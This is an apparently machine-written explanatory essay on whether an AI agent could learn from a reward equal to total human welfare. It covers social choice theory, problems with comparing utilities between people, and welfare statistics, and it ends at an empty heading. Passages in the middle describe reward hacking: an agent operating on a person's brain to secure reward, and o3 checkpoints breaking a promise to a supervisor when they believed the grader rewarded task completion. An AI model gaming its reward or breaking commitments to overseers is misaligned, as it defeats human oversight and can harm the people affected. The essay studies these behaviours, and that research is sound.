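# Can an AI agent read a reward signal for all of humanity, and what could stand in for one?

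## What would a reward signal for all of humanity be?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer system, called an agent, improves by trial and error. The agent acts on its environment, which is everything outside it, and after each action it receives a number called the reward signal. Nobody tells the agent which action was right, so it tries different actions and shifts its behaviour toward those that brought larger numbers.

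At each step $t$, the environment is in some state $S_t$ and the agent takes an action $A_t$. One step later, the agent receives a reward $R_{t+1}$ and the environment is in a new state. For a robot that collects empty cans in an office, the state might be whether its battery is high or low, and the actions might be to search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go and recharge. The designer could give it a reward of 1 for every can and −3 whenever the battery dies and a person has to rescue it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state, and learning means finding a better policy.

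What the agent learns to increase is the total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for less than earlier ones. The standard formula for this discounted return is

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \cdots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1},$$

where the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0$ the agent attends only to the next reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and one step per day, a reward a year away has about 2.6 per cent of the weight of the same reward tomorrow. So the discount rate is already a decision about how much the future matters, and the designer makes it.

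The designer makes the other decisions too. In the office, one rescue cancels the reward for three cans, and the designer chose that ratio, since nothing about offices or cans determines it. These choices can go wrong. If the builder of a chess program rewards it for capturing pieces, because captures often go with winning, the program may learn to capture pieces and still lose. The learning algorithm cannot correct this mistake, because the reward defines the task.

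Defining a reward is easier for games, because an Atari game keeps score and a StarCraft match ends with a winner. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) contrasts games with tasks such as answering email or running a business, where the objective exists only in the intentions of the person who wants the task done. The paper proposes learning a reward function from that person's feedback, but it considers only one agent and one user. It leaves out of scope whose preferences an agent should serve and how to trade one person's off against another's, questions that a designer would have to settle first if the user were all of humanity.

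"Benefit humanity" has no score attached. The obvious candidate is aggregate welfare, one number that combines how well every person's life is going. In its simplest form the reward at each step would be a sum,

$$R_t = W_t = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i(t),$$

where $w_i(t)$ stands for how well person $i$'s life is going at step $t$ and $N$ is the number of people. An agent that learned from this signal would learn to raise the discounted welfare of everybody. Even the plain sum contains choices, though. *Expected Utilitarianism* (2020), which treats reinforcement learning agents as possible utilitarians, mentions several rivals to it: a net good that need not be a sum of individual parts, for instance, or Nick Bostrom's wider count, which takes in all sentient beings past, present and future. And the formula leaves open what $w_i$ is.

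### What the total would add up

On one reading, $w_i$ is felt happiness, or how good life feels to the person living it. This reading suits a designer who hopes to use sensors, since feelings show in faces and voices. But in *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin (2021) proposes that a metric is a good target for an AI only if a life that scored highly on it would be good for the person who lived it. A life inside Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that feeds its user pleasant simulated experiences, would score very well on felt happiness, yet many philosophers judge that such a life would not be good. Direct stimulation of the brain raises the same worry. A committed hedonist can accept that both lives would be good, but a designer who adopts this reading has to accept this too.

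On another reading, $w_i$ measures how far a person gets what they want. Economists have long inferred preferences from choices and represented them as a utility function, and much of AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems act as people intend) has followed them. Butlin describes how an AI built to serve the public good could learn what many people value and promote an aggregate of it. He adds that people value things in several ways, through choices, desires, beliefs about what is good and dispositions to take pleasure, so a designer must specify which of these to aggregate. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people construct their preferences from reasons and values as they go along, change them, and do not always weigh what they care about on a single scale. An aggregate of the preferences people express may therefore fail to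 track aggregate welfare. The paper recommends giving up the single target and having many AI systems, each following norms that the people concerned have agreed on for its role.

The remaining reading concerns what people are able to do, whether or not they do it. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds such an aggregate, starting from a person's ability to attain one particular goal from the present state of the world. Combining these abilities over all the goals the person might have gives that person's power, and combining individuals' power gives the group's present power. Two further steps combine over future times and over the possible courses of events. The robot receives no external reward. It has a model of how people with various goals behave, and it steers toward states where the aggregate is high. The construction deliberately starts without a theory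 of welfare, which makes it attractive to anyone who has given up on agreement about happiness or preference, but it still needs a rule for combining individuals' power. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023), a related proposal that counts control over one's own future as part of well-being, suggests the Generalised Gini Index, a weighted sum that can give more weight to those who have least.

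These readings rank actions differently even in ordinary cases. Suppose an AI assistant has one evening to help a retired man. It can show him films that keep him cheerful until bedtime. It can keep him working on the family history he has said he wants to finish, though he finds the work tedious. Or it can get him a bus pass and teach him the timetable, though he then stays at home anyway. The films score highest on felt happiness, the family history on preference satisfaction, and the bus pass on capability. An agent rewarded for "welfare" would learn a different policy under each reading, and no amount of training would show it that the designer had meant another one.

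### Four conditions on a usable signal

Whichever reading a designer picks, the resulting number has to satisfy four conditions before an agent can learn from it to benefit everyone.

1. The total is defined: some rule turns the welfare of many people into one number, and the rule has a justification.
2. Someone measures it.
3. The agent can detect its own effect on the total soon enough to learn from it.
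4. The agent cannot raise the reading without raising welfare.

A reward signal for all of humanity has to be defined before anyone can measure it, and measured before an agent can learn from it. The literature is divided on measurement. *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* (2022) treats a reward function that directly captures human values as unobservable, which is why designers use stand-ins. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) reports that welfare economics and the science of flourishing have validated measures of well-being for whole populations, and that the gap is in translating them into objectives for AI. Both can be right, because surveys record people's answers, which may not fully reflect how well their lives are going.

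Detection is a form of credit assignment, which means working out which action caused a later change in reward. This can be hard even in Go, where a player makes many moves and learns only at the end whether they won. A total for all of humanity also changes with harvests, wars, elections and the actions of every other person and machine.

A signal can be well defined, regularly measured and quick to respond and still fail the last condition. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent raises the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes an agent that earns reward by helping a person, then operates on the person's brain so that the reward comes whether or not it helps. In the textbook account of reinforcement learning, the agent can't control how its reward is computed. But when people provide the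 reward, they are part of the environment the agent acts on, so its actions can affect the reward they give.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) state the problem mathematically in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They write $r^*$ for the true reward function, which expresses the designer's preferences over outcomes, and $\hat r$ for the approximation that the agent actually optimises. If the designer conveys $r^*$ in a message of $k$ bits, then $k \geq \mathbb{I}(r^*; \hat r)$, where $\mathbb{I}$ is the mutual information, the amount that the approximation reveals about the true function. They then argue that, under their conditions, a safe $\hat r$ would require an impractically large number of bits once the agent is capable enough. The argument covers objectives that score outcomes, including a welfare total. It assumes an agent that knows its environment and optimises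 a fixed $\hat r$ to the limit; the same paper shows that an agent with suitably limited capabilities can avoid catastrophe and deliver valuable results. How badly a signal fails the last condition therefore depends partly on how strongly an agent optimises it. Every substitute for the welfare total has to meet this condition too, since it is an approximation by design.

Even a signal that met all four conditions would determine only what the agent receives in training, and the trained agent may end up with a different goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe a game-playing agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Researchers disagree about whether agents come to pursue reward itself. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that they mostly do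 not. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so an agent rewarded for putting trash in a bin acquires habits to do with trash and has no particular motive to seize the button that delivers the reward. Training does select for high reward, but he thinks this doesn't show that agents will pursue it, because training selects just as strongly for everything that goes along with reward, and evolution selected for genetic fitness without producing creatures that aim at it. Turner limits the argument to one family of algorithms, allows that agents may care about reward in a secondary way, and says that he had not yet analysed reinforcement learning that starts from a pretrained language model. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, studied models of that kind. They took checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training and fine-tuned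 copies on invented documents. In one set of documents, an automatic grader rewarded finishing the task while the company's leaders wanted honesty, and in the other set the roles were reversed. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, in a task that it could complete only by using it. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. An early checkpoint broke it 40 and 24 per cent of the time, so sensitivity to the grader had grown during training. The study covers one training run, tested mostly on short programming tasks, and its measure also counts a model that pleases its grader as a means to some other end. The result doesn't refute Turner's narrower claim about what agents value for its own sake, but it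 makes it hard to be confident that such models will ignore where their reward comes from.

### Local and inferred proxies

If the welfare total fails any of these conditions, a designer has to optimise a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the one they care about but cannot measure. Proxies for human welfare take two forms, which differ in where the number comes from.

A local proxy is a measurement taken from the people an agent deals with or from the results of its recent actions. Examples include a user's thumbs-up, Hibbard's 2001 proposal that AI should learn to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and David Silver and Richard Sutton's more recent idea of rewards based on measured consequences such as heart rate or exam results. Local proxies arrive quickly, and the agent's own action often causes much of the change in them, which makes its effect easier to detect.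 But they miss some of the people the agent affects. For example, a tutoring agent that learns from its pupil's exam results gets no signal from the applicant who loses a university place to that pupil.

An inferred proxy is an estimate computed from the comparisons people make between options or from the way they behave. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare outputs and a model fitted to their choices supplies the reward. Such an estimate can in principle extend to people who never meet the agent, but only through assumptions that connect the data to welfare. Any mistake in those assumptions carries over into the reward.

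The line between local and inferred signals is not always sharp. *A General, Evolution-Inspired Reward Function for Social Robotics* starts with a local signal, a robot's estimate of the emotional state of the person in front of it, and suggests that a designer could combine the satisfaction of many individuals into a single objective. Similarly, a thumbs-up is local when it rewards the answer the user has just read, but becomes part of an inferred signal when a company pools millions of them to predict what other users would approve of.

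## Is there a single total of human welfare to be read?

Adding up everyone's welfare makes sense only if each person's welfare is measured in the same unit. We can add 3 metres to 3 feet because we know how to convert feet to metres, but there is no agreed way to convert one person's welfare scale to another's.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, distinguishes comparisons of welfare levels ("Ann is worse off than Bo") from comparisons of welfare differences, meaning how much each person would gain ("Ann would enjoy this concert ticket more than Bo would"). Ranking options by total welfare requires only comparisons of differences. Changing the zero point on Ann's welfare scale shifts every option's total by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change as long as every option leaves the same number of people alive. An agent whose actions affect the size of the population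 would also need to know the zero point.

### Why utilities have no common unit

Economists can get a scale for one person from that person's choices between gambles. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in the 1940s that if the choices are consistent in certain ways, a utility function $U$ represents them, and the person always picks the gamble with the higher average utility. Differences on this scale have a meaning in behaviour. Ann's gain in moving from $A$ to $A'$ is larger than her gain in moving from $B$ to $B'$ exactly when

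$$\tfrac12 U(A') + \tfrac12 U(B) > \tfrac12 U(B') + \tfrac12 U(A),$$

that is, when she prefers a coin toss between $A'$ and $B$ to a coin toss between $B'$ and $A$.

No coin toss of this sort compares Ann's gain with Bo's, because each chooses only among their own prospects. If $U$ represents Ann's choices, so does $aU + b$ for any positive $a$ and any $b$, so her choices don't determine a unique scale for her utility.

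Rewards in reinforcement learning can be rescaled in the same way. Daswani and Leike (2015), in *A Definition of Happiness for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, note that replacing every reward $r$ with $cr + d$, where $c$ is positive, leaves the learning problem essentially unchanged. The discounted return $G$ becomes $cG + d/(1-\gamma)$ for every policy, so the best policy is still the best. Even a perfect copy of a person's reward function would therefore not provide a scale for comparing it with another person's.

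Suppose an agent has to choose between options A and B, which affect only Ann and Bo. Ann gains 0.2 from having A instead of B, and Bo loses 0.3.

| Option | Ann | Bo | Total | Total after doubling Ann's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.8 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.7 |

The first total favours B and the second favours A. Ann's preferences are the same in both, and no choice she could make would show which scale is right. An agent rewarded with one total would learn to do the opposite of an agent rewarded with the other.

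### Rules that use only rankings

A designer might respond by discarding the numbers and keeping only each person's ranking of the options. A social welfare function is economists' term for a rule that turns many people's preferences or welfare into one ranking or score. Majority vote, the obvious candidate here, can fail with only three people. If their rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, then two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No reward function can express this result, because A's reward would have to be larger than B's, B's larger than C's, and C's larger than A's.

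Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not peculiar to majority vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) gives his conditions in their standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the social ranking agrees.
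- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences prevail whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the social ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

With more than two options, no rule meets all five.

The theorem applies only to rules that take rankings as their sole input. It does not prove, as people sometimes claim it does, that no measure of social welfare can exist. Rankings don't show how strongly Ann prefers A, or whether her preference is stronger than Bo's. Arrow left this information out deliberately. He wrote that "it seems to make no sense to add the utility of one individual" to that of another, so he thought a rule could do nothing useful with strengths of preference even if somebody measured them.

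Critics have also attacked the conditions. Unrestricted domain seems excessive when something is known about people's preferences in advance, for example that each person wants more cake for themselves. But even with this knowledge, a vote may not settle the matter. Three selfish people voting on how to divide a cake may never reach a stable result, because two of them can always propose a division that takes from the third.

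### What comparisons between people permit

Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework in 1970 to include utilities as well as rankings. Comparing utilities between people makes it possible to avoid the theorem's conclusion, but knowing only the strength of each person's preferences does not. If each person's utility differences are meaningful but nobody can compare them with anyone else's, dictatorship is still the only rule that satisfies unanimity, independence and continuity (the requirement that tiny changes in the data do not reverse a strict ranking).

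Sen, Kevin Roberts, Claude d'Aspremont and Louis Gevers worked out which rules each kind of comparison allows. *Welfarist Control Design* (Hall, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) collects the results for engineers who automate the sharing of electricity, water or road space. Restated in terms of welfare, the results are as follows.

| What the designer may compare across people | Rules that remain |
|---|---|
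| Nothing | One person decides; or, given a fixed benchmark outcome, the product of everyone's gains over it |
| Levels only | The welfare of whoever holds a fixed rank; with a further requirement of equity, the worst off |
| Differences only | A weighted sum, or the plain sum if everyone counts alike |
| Levels and differences | The average, adjusted for how unequal the distribution is |

A designer who adds up welfare across people assumes that one person's gain in welfare can be compared with another's. A designer who assumes only that levels of welfare can be compared will have a different objective.

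The product in the first row, which economists associate with John Nash's theory of bargaining, ranks the options the same way on any scale for Ann, because doubling her scale doubles the product for every option. But the ranking depends on the benchmark from which each person's gains are measured. If the benchmark is 0 for both Ann and Bo, option A scores 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 and option B scores 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35, so B wins. If Ann's benchmark is 0.4 and Bo's is still 0, option A scores 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 and option B scores 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07, so A wins. Hall and colleagues apply the rule to households whose solar panels feed a crowded grid, where cutting a household off completely is a natural worst case to use as the benchmark. Humanity as a whole has no such obvious benchmark, and using the present state of the world would build today's inequalities into the rule.

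### Harsanyi's weights

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, reached a sum by a different route, and people who work on AI alignment often appeal to his theorem. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues state it for an AI system. Suppose that every person chooses between gambles consistently, in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense, and that the AI does too. Suppose also that everyone holds the same beliefs about what is likely, and that the AI prefers $x$ to $y$ whenever all the people do. Then the AI's utility function must have the form

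$$U(x) = w_1U_1(x) + w_2U_2(x) + \cdots + w_nU_n(x),$$

with weights $w_i$ that do not depend on the outcome.

This doesn't contradict Sen's result. Harsanyi's theorem applies to one set of preferences at a time, whereas Arrow and Sen require a single rule that gives related answers across different sets of preferences. This weaker requirement lets the theorem produce a sum without comparing people, but the theorem doesn't determine the weights. The AI picks B if Ann and Bo each have a weight of 1, but A if Ann's weight is 2, and both choices satisfy every assumption. Doubling Ann's weight has the same effect as doubling her scale, so an instruction to weigh everyone equally has no meaning until someone has fixed the scales.

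Harsanyi argued for equal weights by imagining a person who has the same chance of being anyone. He reasoned that this person would want the average utility to be as high as possible. But to calculate that average, the person must already know how being Ann compares with being Bo. Separately, Arrow and John Rawls objected that utilities taken from gambles reflect people's attitudes to gambling, and that these attitudes have no moral significance. Harsanyi rejected this, but if Arrow and Rawls are right, even a correctly weighted sum of such utilities might not be a sum of welfare.

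### Can ordinary judgement supply the unit?

People do compare different people's gains in daily life. In Harsanyi's example, someone with a spare ticket to a Mozart concert wonders which friend would enjoy it most. He describes the judgement with an "extended utility function" $V(A_i, R_i)$, where $A_i$ is person $i$'s situation and $R_i$ lists the traits that make $i$'s tastes differ from other people's: genes, education and experience. The psychological laws in $V$ are the same for everybody, so anyone who knew them could measure Ann's gain and Bo's gain on one scale. Harsanyi accepts that nobody knows $V$ well, and concludes that such comparisons are often mistaken, especially across cultures, but not meaningless.

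That seems right about the concert ticket, but it leaves a problem for a machine that learns from behaviour. The choices of people with traits $R$ reveal $V$ only up to a scale and a shift, which could differ for each $R$. In practice, comparisons between people with different traits rely on the assumption that people who resemble each other feel things about equally strongly, and this assumption weakens as the people become less alike. Harsanyi admits that he might be unable to tell whether admirers of some esoteric abstract art enjoy it greatly or deceive themselves. He adds that few moral or political decisions depend on such cases, but an agent serving all of humanity would meet many more of them than a voter does.

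Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, also defends comparisons, using the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth's idea of a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice. If each increment counts as one unit for everyone, the total is the number of increments. This would be a real unit, and an experiment could in principle find it, but the experiment could not show that Ann's increment is worth as much as Bo's. If Ann makes finer distinctions among her feelings, she has more increments between misery and bliss, so the count gives her more weight.

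Sen also developed a more modest position, that comparisons are partly possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the case of one person who finds a mask inconvenient and another who will fall severely ill if the first doesn't wear it. Few people need an exact exchange rate to decide that case. For Ann and Bo, let $k$ be the number by which Ann's scale should be multiplied to match Bo's. Option A is better when $0.2k > 0.3$, that is, when $k$ is above 1.5. If everyone agrees that $k$ lies between 0.5 and 1.4, B is better whatever the exact value. If the agreed range runs from 0.5 to 3, neither option ranks above the other. This approach fits how people reason and would settle some large questions. It doesn't give a reward signal, though, because a reward is one number and will rank A against B even when the evidence doesn't support a ranking. An agent built on partial comparisons would need a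 range of rewards and a rule for what to do when they conflict.

### Giving everyone the same range

A designer can also remove the freedom by arbitrarily setting each person's worst option to 0 and best option to 1. Economists call summing these normalised utilities relative utilitarianism. This method requires no judgement about particular people and gives a definite total.

However, it breaks independence of irrelevant alternatives, as Hall and colleagues show with a small example. Two people bear costs of 2 and 4 under option x, 4 and 2 under option y, and 3 and 3 under option z. Each person's costs span a range of 2, so after division by the range, x and y both total 3 and tie. If z instead costs them 1 and 8, the ranges become 3 and 6, x totals 4/3 and y totals 5/3, and x wins even though x and y haven't changed. Someone who wants x can therefore get it by making a third option look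 terrible for a person who prefers y. An agent that keeps discovering new options would keep rescaling everyone's costs.

Normalising also treats the distance from worst to best as equally important for everybody. If a choice determines whether Bo lives or dies, but only changes the colour of Ann's bus, a range of 0 to 1 gives both the same stake. Setting 0 and 1 at the worst and best possible lives makes this less absurd, but then the scale depends on what the designer takes those lives to be.

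### A unit from shared preferences

The most recent attempt to justify a unit comes from Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*. They ask when a planner who knows only people's preferences could consistently treat everyone's utility as measured in the same unit. Their unit is a kind of transfer. Write $\varphi_t(x)$ for the state of society $x$ after the addition of $t$ units of some good, which may be an ordinary commodity or something more abstract, such as a proportional increase in everything people consume. The utilities of a group are comparable if one such good satisfies

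$$u_i(\varphi_t(x)) = u_i(x) + t$$

for every person $i$, every state $x$ and every feasible amount $t$. One more unit of the good then adds exactly one to everybody's utility.

A good can serve as the unit only if adding the same amount of it to two states never reverses anyone's preference between them ("no wealth effects") and everyone always wants more of it. States must also vary continuously along at least two dimensions, and utilities must be smooth, with no flat points. Caradonna and Raines prove that, under these conditions, a planner who relies only on differences in the common unit, treats people alike, respects unanimity and obeys independence has to rank states by the plain sum. For groups that meet the conditions, the theorem answers Arrow, who once said that he would like to be a utilitarian but asked, "What are those objects we are adding up?"

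It is doubtful that humanity qualifies. To qualify, there must be some small change at every state that raises everyone's utility at the same rate, so there must always be something that everybody wants. Caradonna and Raines acknowledge that no unit exists when preferences are too opposed. Two people with exactly opposite preferences are enough to rule one out, and finding such a pair among eight billion people is a real possibility.

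Where a unit exists, there may be several, and they can give different totals. For preferences over gambles, one unit gives Harsanyi's weighted sum, another gives relative utilitarianism, and a third gives Nash's product. If people's preferences are varied enough, the only units are these and mixtures of them, which rules out most ways of assigning numbers to people. But the paper leaves the final choice to "additional economic or normative considerations", and does not claim that its utilities measure what people actually feel.

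In Caradonna and Raines's tax example, the choice of unit changes which tax a planner picks. Three households have budgets of 1, 1 and 2, and a government can raise the same revenue by taxing either of two goods. The richest household spends 80 per cent of its budget on the first good. If the unit is a proportional increase in consumption, the losses total 0.65 from taxing the first good and 0.88 from taxing the second, so the planner taxes the first. If the planner instead adds up losses in money at a fixed set of reference prices, the totals are 1.55 and 1.31, and the planner taxes the second. Caradonna and Raines show that the money figures share no common unit in their sense, which is a reason to distrust that sum. But the proportional unit also relies on a judgement that losing one per cent of one's consumption matters equally to rich and poor. Someone may well accept that judgement,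 but the households' preferences don't establish it.

### Could the brain supply it?

Brains learn partly from internal reward signals. If these provided the missing scale and a device could read them, a designer could add Ann's reward to Bo's. Butlin examines a simpler proposal, that an AI should promote whatever scores highly on one person's reward function. By this he means the person's innate disposition to treat things such as food, company and injury as good or bad for the purpose of learning. He sees some promise in the proposal because making progress in learning seems to be rewarding in itself, so a life high in reward might include knowledge and achievement as well as food.

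His reasons for pessimism matter more here. Unlike a robot, which receives its reward from outside, an animal has to generate its own reward signal from what it perceives, so the signal can be high when nothing good is happening. How reward relates to pleasure is uncertain. People also appear to use several learning systems at once, which may have different reward functions. Reinforcement learning may even be a poor model of human choice altogether, in which case there would be no reward function to read.

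A reading would raise the old problem again even if Butlin's doubts were answered. Two brains could learn identically while one produced signals twice as large as the other. Besides, the chemical messenger dopamine, the best-known candidate for such a signal, tracks something closer to surprise: how much better things have turned out than the brain expected. Daswani and Leike propose this quantity as a definition of happiness for learning agents,

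$$r_t + \gamma \hat V(\text{after}) - \hat V(\text{before}),$$

where $\hat V$ is the agent's estimate of its future reward before and after the latest step. They find that rescaling the rewards changes the size of this number but not its sign, so across agents one can compare only who is happy and who is unhappy. They also prove that an agent that knows its world perfectly has an expected happiness of zero. An AI that was rewarded for the sum of such signals could do well by keeping people's expectations low.

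### Is a total the right thing to want?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would prefer agreed norms to a total of human preferences even if somebody solved the problem of units. Part of their case is that which preferences belong in the total depends on what the designer wants to know. Most users might say they would enjoy a language model that writes copyrighted stories. Adding up those answers is reasonable if the designer wants to know about users' immediate welfare, but they are the wrong data if the designer wants users' judgement of what is right all things considered. In that case, copyright holders may deserve a veto.

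The remaining arguments are practical. Using one system to optimise humanity's preferences would run into the difficulties of central planning and concentrate enormous power. No developer with a realistic chance of building such a system has an incentive to make it impartial. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues expect people to agree on norms far more easily than on a single scale for ranking every outcome.

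These are good reasons not to give one agent control of the world based on a single number. They give less support to the idea that anyone can avoid weighing people against each other. People negotiating a norm also settle who gives way to whom, and the outcome depends on what each party could get without an agreement, much as the choice between Ann and Bo depended on the benchmark. Norms do avoid the need to rank everything. A rule that self-driving cars must stop at red lights requires a few comparisons between drivers and pedestrians, but no ranking of all possible futures.

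Any method of combining many people's welfare into one total gives each person a weight, even if its designers never discuss weights. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) shows that fitting one reward to many people's conflicting judgements amounts, under idealised conditions, to using an eighteenth-century voting rule. A survey that asks everyone to rate their life from 0 to 10 treats a one-point difference as equal for every person. Adding up people's power instead of their welfare also requires weights.

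A total of human welfare can be defined as a weighted sum by anyone who writes down the weights. Arrow's theorem excludes a total made from rankings alone, and Sen's result excludes a rule built on strengths of preference that can't be compared between people, but neither excludes a weighted sum. Observation can narrow the reasonable choices of weights, as it does when we compare one person's severe illness with another's inconvenience. But every method that goes further assumes whose gains are equal to whose, and an agent could not learn whether that assumption is true from data about people, because the data would look the same if it were false.

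## Do existing statistics measure it?

Several organisations publish figures that sum up how whole populations are doing, each with its own built-in weights. The figures differ in how much of people's lives they measure, how many people they cover and how long they take to be published.

### Income and human development

The most familiar statistic is income per person. Statisticians divide a country's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything it produces in a year, by its population. They then adjust for prices, so that a dollar buys about as much in one country as in another. This counts every dollar equally, although most people would say that an extra thousand dollars does more for a farm labourer than for a millionaire.

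Surveys of how people rate their own lives support this. *International evidence on happiness and social media* (Helliwell, Aknin and colleagues, 2026), the World Happiness Report chapter with the annual ranking, found that the logarithm of income explains countries' average ratings better than income itself. In its equation, doubling income per person goes with a rise of about 0.2 points on a 0-to-10 scale, other things equal, whether the doubling starts from $2,000 or $40,000. Income figures also arrive late. GDP data for 2025 did not exist yet when the chapter came out in March 2026, so the researchers used growth forecasts instead.

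The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) introduced the Human Development Index (HDI) in 1990 as a broader measure. According to The Daily Star's *Takeaways from Bangladesh’s latest human development indicators* (2025), it combines life expectancy at birth, income per head, the schooling adults have had and the schooling children can expect. Children also count because deaths in infancy lower life expectancy. The 2025 edition ranked 193 countries on data for 2023. UNDP's *Human Development Report 2026*, published in December 2026, reports that the global index rose by 0.001 in 2025, compared with about 0.005 a year before 2020. The world economy kept growing at around 2.3 per cent a year, according to Down To Earth's *Global human development progress hits 35-year low*, so an agent rewarded for income would have scored much better in 2025 than one rewarded for the HDI.

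Longevity and schooling are conditions for a good life, but a person can have both and be miserable. Our World in Data's *Human Development Index* (2025) lists subjective well-being, inequality and sustainability among the things the index does not capture. UNDP also decides how many years of school make up for a year of life.

### Attempts at a direct reading

Edgeworth, whose just perceivable increments offered one possible unit of happiness, also imagined an instrument to record it. Edgeworth, in *Mathematical psychics* (1881), described a "hedonimeter" that would continually register how much pleasure a person was feeling. If the needle stands at height $h(t)$ at time $t$, the person's happiness between two moments is the area under the curve,

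$$H = \int_{t_0}^{t_1} h(t)\,dt,$$

so an hour at height 4 counts as much as four hours at height 1. Edgeworth believed that advances in "physio-psychology" would make the device possible, according to Colander (2007), in *Retrospectives*. Nobody has built one.

Ninety years later, the British cybernetician Stafford Beer tried something cruder for a whole country. The MIT Press Reader's *Project Cybersyn* recounts that he received a letter from Chile in July 1971. Salvador Allende's government was taking over the country's most important industries and hoped that computers and cybernetics, the study of control and feedback, would help to manage them. The resulting Project Cybersyn included Beer's "algedonic" meter, named after the Greek words for pain and pleasure. *The Planning Machine* (2018) describes it as a dial that people could turn in their living rooms to any point between extreme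 unhappiness and complete bliss. Beer planned to connect the dials through the television networks so that officials in a control room could watch the nation's total happiness respond to their decisions.

Very little of this existed. Beer's colleagues made only a handful of prototype meters, according to *Project Cybersyn*, a set of notes on a history of the project. Metaphorum, an organisation devoted to Beer's work, says that a prototype control room was in Santiago in 1972 but never became operational. Chile had two computers at the time, and most of the data travelled by telex. A finished network would have been fast, but it would have counted only households with a television and a dial. A household that disliked the government could also have left its dial at the bottom.

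The closest thing to Beer's display that has run for years is the Hedonometer, which Peter Dodds and Chris Danforth built at the University of Vermont. It works on a list of about 10,000 common English words, each with a happiness score from 1 to 9. If a word $w$ has score $h(w)$ and makes up a share $p(w)$ of the listed words in a day's tweets, the happiness of that day is

$$\bar h = \sum_w p(w)\,h(w).$$

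The word "happy" scores the same in "I am not happy" as in "I am happy". Such errors may matter little across billions of words, and Dodds, Harris and colleagues (2011) used more than 28 billion words from over 50 million Twitter users. According to the Vermont newspaper Seven Days, the team later received a random tenth of all tweets every day, but only about a third of tweets are in English.

The index responded to events. It fell to its lowest value in 13 years on 31 May 2020, during the protests that followed the killing of George Floyd. The New York Times' *How is everybody doing?* (2020) called this the saddest day on record, "or at least, the saddest day on Twitter". That qualification is fair, because the index left out people who don't tweet, and the Hedonometer team describes its subject as how people present themselves to the outside world. The index also depended on Twitter giving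 researchers free access. According to Everything PR News, a trade site, the live updates stopped after Twitter ended that access in 2023.

### The ladder question

The other approach is to ask people directly. The polling company Gallup has done so since 2005 in its World Poll, which supplies the data for the World Happiness Report. Interviewers ask people to imagine a ladder with steps numbered from 0, the worst possible life for them, to 10, the best, and to say which step they stand on now. The World Happiness Report prefers this single question to an index because respondents decide for themselves what matters in a life. The question also gives everyone the same range, as relative utilitarianism does.

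In the 2026 ranking, which averages the answers from 2023 to 2025, Finland comes first of 147 countries with 7.764 and Afghanistan last with 1.446. There is good evidence that these averages measure something real. Helliwell and colleagues found that they had fallen by more than a point in eight countries since 2006–2010, most of them in or near war zones. Six variables, including income, healthy life expectancy and having someone to count on, explain more than three-quarters of the variation between countries and years. Four of these variables come from the same interviews as the ladder answers, so a cheerful respondent might give cheerful answers to everything. To test this, the researchers used the answers of a random half of each country's respondents to explain the other half's ladder scores, and the estimated effects shrank by less than 6 per cent.

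Researchers agree less about how sensitive the ladder is. In *A Debate on the Strengths, Limitations, Uses and Misuses*, Rausch, Haidt and colleagues published an exchange between the economist David Blanchflower, who had questioned the poll's reliability, and Gallup's Jonathan Rothwell and Rajesh Srinivasan. The Gallup researchers reported that the share of Americans who were "thriving", rating both their present and their expected lives highly, fell from 66 per cent in 2007 to 57 per cent in 2009, during the financial crisis. It did not fall between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic began, even though the share who had worried a lot the day before rose from 35 to 43 per cent. Blanchflower objected that people's answers contradict each other: 48 per cent of Americans who put themselves on step 3 or lower said they had enjoyed themselves the previous day. These answers conflict only if both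 questions measure the same thing. Someone with a bad marriage and a bad job can still enjoy an evening with friends. The ladder measures people's judgement of their lives and only indirectly their feelings, so a designer who wanted to total felt happiness would need a different survey.

### What happens when the scale is relabelled

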